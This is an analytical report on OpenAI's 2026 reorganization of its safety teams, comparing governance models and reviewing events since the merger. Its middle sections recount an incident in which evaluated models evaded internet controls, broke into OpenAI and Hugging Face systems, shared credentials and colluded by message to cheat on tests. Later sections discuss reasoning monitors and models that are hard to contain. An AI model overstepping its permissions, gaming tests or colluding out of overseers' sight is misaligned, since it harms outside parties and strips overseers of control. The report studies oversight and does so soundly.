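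There is much less evidence that embedding alone prevents accidents. In NASA's early years, its engineers and contractors worked closely together on safety, and the agency's methods were very highly regarded. But three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 in 1967, and Congress responded by demanding separate safety offices. The technical authority was meant to combine the benefits of both arrangements, since its members would be engineers who understood the shuttle but did not depend on the program's money.

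### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies divide this work using a model called the three lines of defense. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied it to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023).

The first line is the people who build and run the product. They create the risk and are mainly responsible for managing it. At an AI company these are researchers and product teams, so a researcher who designs a bad grader is responsible for the resulting problem. The second line is risk specialists, who advise the builders, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to management.

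OpenAI's safety systems organization does two of these jobs. Staff who train models to refuse dangerous requests are builders, even if their job titles contain "safety", while those who test whether the finished model is dangerous are risk specialists. Putting the trainers under a research executive therefore fits Schuett's framework well, but putting the testers there fits it badly. However, the framework doesn't require the testers to report to the board, and risk specialists in most companies work for management.

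OpenAI's clearest gap is in internal audit. Auditors would report to Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee, at the top of the company, but the committee has no known investigators of its own. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not be good enough to notice a problem. He bases his case on practice in other industries because AI companies have too short a record to test it.

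### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's closest competitors also mix research and safety at senior levels. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether to release the model. Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer. This gave him more formal power over releases than OpenAI's framework gives Glaese.

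Anthropic added some checks on that power. The policy required the two decision-makers to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Staff could report violations anonymously, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these rules show how it approached the conflict of interest but may not show who approves a model today.

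Google DeepMind has combined the work of its safety researchers but separated some of the review. In an August 2024 summary of their work, its safety researchers described one organization, under Anca Dragan, that included long-term alignment research, safety training for the company's Gemini models and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI created a similar organization under Glaese two years later.

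Google DeepMind used committees for review. In April 2025, it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, and a separate council on artificial general intelligence (AGI) led by Shane Legg, a cofounder and the company's chief AGI scientist. Its Frontier Safety Framework of that year required a governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the company released a model above certain danger levels. An operating executive has different incentives from a research leader, but both work for a company that wants to sell the model.

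Neither company's example proves that integration is safe, but both make it harder to present OpenAI's merger as unusual among its competitors. Comparing such companies' accident records would reveal very little about how reporting lines affect safety, because there are only a few of them and they differ in so many ways.

### What carries over to OpenAI

The bank studies support critics of the merger who want safety staff closer to the board, but they offer little support for restoring Heidecke's old position. He probably reported to Altman until March 2026, and banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worst. The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's change would be a bank that moved its risk officer from the chief executive to the head of lending, but Aebi and colleagues had no group of such banks. Giving Jain a direct reporting line to Kolter's committee would follow their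 advice more closely than restoring the one to Altman.

NASA's experience is most relevant to how safety work is funded. If Glaese can cut the computing power for a test whose result might delay her researchers, Jain's testers are in much the same position as the shuttle's safety staff. A fixed budget that only Altman or the board could reduce would help, and OpenAI could introduce one without undoing the merger.

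The power to grant exceptions is harder to copy, because OpenAI's standards are much vaguer than a specification for foam. An independent body would need clearer rules before its independence could make much difference.

OpenAI also moves faster than NASA did. NASA launched a few shuttles a year and knew the design well, while OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its first warning, which is little time for outsiders to learn how a model behaves. An AI model could also hurt many people who own no shares in its developer, whereas a bank's shareholders lose money when its risk officer fails, which gives the bank some reason to listen to that officer. The results from banks may therefore make voluntary caution look easier than it is for AI developers.

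## What has happened at OpenAI since the merger

Since July, OpenAI has put more safety work into training its models and has paused or dropped several projects. It has also fired three safety researchers, who say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Most of this followed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out within days of the merger, so it is hard to tell how much the new structure contributed.

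If Chen was right, safety staff should have become involved with models earlier since the merger than they did before it. The critics would expect safety concerns to have rarely delayed anything, and employees who objected to have suffered for it. These tests are rough, because a company can delay a model for reasons it doesn't disclose, and there is no record of objections that employees were too frightened to make.

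### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. The models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents working on separate test questions exchanged messages, shared login credentials and divided up the work, mainly to cheat on the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers.

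The table sets OpenAI's dates for the incident beside those of the reorganization.

| Date in 2026 | The incident | OpenAI's safety leadership |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents | Heidecke leads safety systems, probably under Chen |
| Late May | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access | No change |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | No change |
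| About July 8 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and the agents start exchanging messages again | Heidecke tells staff that week that he is leaving |
| July 10 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials | WIRED reports the merger |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Glaese runs the safety teams |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | No change |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff begin stopping the evaluations | No change |
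| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | No change |
| End of July | OpenAI is still investigating | OpenAI divides up the Preparedness work |

The misbehavior started about two months before the merger, so the merger can't have caused it or OpenAI's failure to act on it in May. It is less clear who was responsible for letting the evaluations resume around July 8, before OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing. Heidecke announced his departure that week, and either he or Glaese could have been running the safety teams, because the date of Chen's memo is unknown. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or whether the safety teams had a say in it.

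The agents were then active for eleven days before the security alert. Glaese was in charge for most of that time, but she had inherited the monitoring arrangements and had two weeks at most to change them.

The timing was still unfortunate, because the "messy reorganization" that WIRED described in its August article, *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, affected the people most likely to recognize misaligned behavior. It is unknown whether the reorganization slowed anyone down in July.

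### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The observations from late May are the best evidence for Chen's complaint about coordination, because the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand them. The security team removed exposed credentials, repaired the affected system and let the tests continue. The repair erased the agents' messages as a side effect.

According to OpenAI, a team noticed something and leaders elsewhere did not understand it. This is the kind of failure that a better structure might fix. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarized the events as OpenAI seeing its models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. That wording suggests a different failure, in which the company as a whole knew and chose to continue.

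The merger did little to close this gap, however. It joined safety to research, while security probably stayed under Brockman. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later traced it to misaligned behavior. An alignment researcher working on the July 5 incident might have asked why the agents were writing to each other at all. Involving one would have required a link between safety and security, which the merger did not create.

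OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents. They read models' written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behavior. But even a weaker monitor would have had days of messages to check.

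OpenAI runs these evaluations to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, so the accident happened during safety work, not in a product team's project that safety staff had yet to review. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort on it. It's unclear which team chose or reviewed the tasks.

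When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that the behavior had also been growing during training. Complex cheating had become more common, and training had then reinforced it. Unauthorized messages between agents had also increased. A safety team that was watching the run and could change the model's rewards would have had a chance to intervene weeks before the attack. This supports Chen's case for early involvement much better than anything OpenAI published when it announced the merger.

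The attack is less helpful to either side in the argument about releases. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be a product, whereas most critics feared that a safety team inside research could not hold back a product. OpenAI's release reviews would not have applied to the model in the ordinary way, and Constantin raised the possibility that Europe's AI rules don't cover it either. A head of safety with an absolute veto over launches could have blocked every launch without preventing the attack.

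### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has said much more about what the models did than about what its employees did. At a media event on July 23, Brockman avoided questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report came out on August 26. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and did not describe employees' reasoning at all. He thought OpenAI knew it had a problem but wrongly considered it "mostly prosaic".

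METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the same day. OpenAI describes their investigation as covering "model alignment issues", which is narrower than how the company handled warnings. They also had only one week of data on the models' activity, as Senator Blumenthal's letter noted. That can reveal a lot about how agents behave, but not who read the warnings in May or who approved the restart in July.

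The missing information about employees' decisions matters more for judging the merger than the missing model reasoning. Critics would have a clear example for their argument if a research manager overruled a safety specialist who objected to the restart, while Chen would have one for the opposing argument if nobody in safety heard about it. OpenAI presumably knows from its own investigation whether either happened.

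### More safety work during training

OpenAI brought safety work into training after July. In its August 26 post, it promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, and it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluations in which the model can use tools. For Astra and similar models, the rule also covers any other internal work with tools.

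OpenAI also changed what it trains models to do. It is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. A model can now earn a reward for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. Safety staff can make changes like these much more easily with the researchers' cooperation.

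Some safety staff were already working closely on the models. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that before Korbak was dismissed in the autumn, he studied why misbehavior had become harder to detect from the written reasoning of Astra and related models. This was much the kind of work Chen wanted safety staff to do, since it addressed a specific fault in an important model.

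But OpenAI did not fix the fault before it released Astra in September. The model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The three researchers quote Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Safety staff can therefore be involved early and still see a model released with a problem they care about. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behavior and other safeguards made up for the problem, and that judgment may have been right.

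OpenAI seems to have mostly done what Chen promised about training. The company attributes the changes to the attack and Astra's hacking ability, and its August post does not mention the merger. The remedies in the post are rules about when to escalate a warning, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. None is a new reporting line. Glaese may have made the changes easier to carry out, but OpenAI would probably have made many of them under Heidecke, because its models had just attacked another company.

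### Delays since July

Safety concerns have delayed work at OpenAI since the merger. Besides pausing training for two weeks and holding its largest run for longer, the company quarantined the internal model behind most of the attack and let other research resume only gradually, as teams met the new security requirements. OpenAI wrote that this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". By the end of September it had also paused training of its most advanced models, apparently for a second time, and announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

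These delays count against the prediction that a merged organization would never slow down. But most of them are weak evidence about the effect of reporting lines, because almost any management would have paused something after OpenAI's models had attacked outsiders and while senators were writing to Altman. Dropping one version of a model also may not delay the next by much.

The slowdown of Astra in early August is better evidence, because OpenAI acted before Astra itself had harmed anyone, which is how the system should work. The people who produced the evidence that led to the slowdown probably worked under Jain and Glaese. But OpenAI released the model less than a month later, and nobody outside the company knows whether its specialists wanted more time.

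OpenAI was slow to respond to at least one alarm after the attack. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of an essay by the departing employee David Robinson, OpenAI's strengthened defenses soon failed again during a training run. The monitors raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. That is five times the limit in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, but it is unclear whether this alert was in that class or whether the rule was already in force.

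This is an improvement on the eleven days in July. It also suggests that the weak point may be how quickly someone acts on an alarm, which changing managers does not necessarily improve. OpenAI says it eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases automatically, which would make the reporting line irrelevant for the first few hours of an emergency.

### Warnings that executives ignored

On September 29, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to assess their capabilities or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security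 measures.

The newspaper saw the emails, so the exchange is well established. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the employees' accounts. According to The Straits Times's summary, OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The warnings are poor evidence for restoring the old structure, because OpenAI still had a separate head of safety when they were made. They reached senior executives but had no effect, because the executives cared more about the release date. Critics of the merger worry about a different problem, that a shared manager will stop warnings from reaching the top.

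Two emails are limited evidence, however. The published accounts don't specify the employees' team, which executives answered, or whether Heidecke supported the complaint. If he did, the episode would show that a head of safety could lose such a dispute, but if he never heard of it, the episode would show little about his authority. "Months before" the attack could also mean before or after March 24, when Altman gave up direct oversight of safety.

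The emails were written before Glaese took charge, so they can't show whether the new structure is better or worse. They show how easily executives could favor a deadline over monitoring, and most of the senior people who could have made that choice are still there. Chen, Brockman and Altman kept their jobs in July. The merger can have helped only if Glaese is better than her predecessors at persuading them, or is willing to order the monitoring herself.

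The New York Times report was mainly about security, which the merger did not change. According to 凤凰网, employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. Outside security researchers also said that OpenAI had at first ignored their reports of flaws, including one that let them read employees' internal messages.

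In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Five people then told reporters that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams several times since 2022, so the latest reorganization is unlikely to be the only cause of the problem.

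### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson led the safety team's work on transparency. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier models. In early October he announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned, and wrote that the company's "culture is broken".

He objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). As models become more capable, the failures get bigger. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

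Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants, which have several layers of protection so that one person pressing the wrong button should not cause a meltdown. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. In his account, everyone was too rushed to consider major changes.

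He proposed that AI companies borrow much more from industries that already manage dangerous technology. He also proposed that, before building significantly stronger systems, they develop the science to make sure a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He doubted that companies would do this by themselves, so he thought the pressure had to come from outside.

Published summaries of the essay contain no complaint about the merger. Robinson described a way of working that he had seen under several safety leaders and that had helped make OpenAI successful. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, he also thought the debate had to go deeper than particular rules or new laws. By that standard, moving safety staff from one executive to another is a minor change.

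His criticism does bear on Chen's argument, though. Closer contact between safety staff and researchers helps OpenAI find and fix faults faster, which improves trial and error. But it doesn't help much if the first failure is too serious to learn from. A separate safety team wouldn't solve that problem either unless it could require stronger evidence before a model was built or used, and few of the merger's critics asked for that.

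Some online commenters suspected Robinson's motives and argued that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much they have earned from its shares. That would be useful to know, but it has little bearing on whether trial and error is safe. He also seems to have decided to leave quite late, since he was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on September 10. He criticized the company publicly as he was leaving, so his case does not show what would happen to an employee who did so and stayed.

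### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak serving as METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the dispute concerned confidential information shared with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The company called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

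The researchers answered on October 8 with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another body called the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the story had hurt their own efforts to limit such designs. Each also had a more specific defense:

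- Korbak said the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along. He had tried to follow them as they stood, while keeping in close contact with outside investigators.
- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models easy to monitor. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
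- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

These answers narrow the disagreement over Balesni and Korbak largely to whether they had permission, since Balesni did share material outside the company and Korbak did talk to outsiders at length. Wang's case, which is about access to information, looks quite different. OpenAI's public statement covers all three in the same general terms, which makes it impossible to judge whether each of them deserved dismissal.

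Joshua Achiam, the former chief futurist, made a similar point. According to 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI may have good reasons for not describing that information, but until it does, its employees will find it as hard as everyone else to work out what the three did wrong.

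The researchers' main complaint is that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Even a justified dismissal can have this effect. A tester who needs an outside virologist's opinion on a result may decide not to call, even if no manager has forbidden it.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) went further and said the three had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. They don't make that accusation in their letter. They praise the company's past openness, say they are proud of the Hugging Face investigation and ask OpenAI to keep working with outside experts.

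The three don't blame the merger in their letter either, and part of it is evidence in the merger's favor. They wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Glaese had been in charge for nearly three months by then. If they are right, the new reporting line had not stopped anyone from speaking up by that point, and the damage came from the dismissals and how OpenAI handled them. Former employees who wanted to criticize Glaese or the new structure could easily have done so in this letter.

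Other employees had spoken publicly after the merger. According to the letter, 394 people at OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition published in late July about controlling the speed of AI development. Wang coined the term "pacing". The letter doesn't suggest that OpenAI punished anyone for signing, but joining hundreds of colleagues in a general request is easier than objecting alone to a particular launch.

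The firings may still reflect poorly on the new structure. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, and as an alignment researcher he probably worked in Glaese's organization. If his account is correct, his own managers' approval did not protect him. The critics expected research managers to suppress objections, but it would also be a problem if a manager were sympathetic and couldn't protect people who take risks for safety. A separate head of safety might have had the same problem. It is not publicly known who decided to fire the three or whether Glaese agreed.

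The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set clear rules for contact with outside safety groups. The company partly met the first request in November by keeping METR among its assessors. The new agreements contain clearer rules about who may talk to whom, but they allow much less than the open collaboration the researchers wanted to defend.

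### Fears about unreleased models

In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

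OpenAI employees were evidently still willing to talk about their fears after the October dismissals, at least to reporters. That is a poor substitute for raising them inside the company, where someone could act on them before a launch. But the report makes it harder to attribute the fears to the merger, because people at Anthropic had the same fears without going through OpenAI's reorganization.
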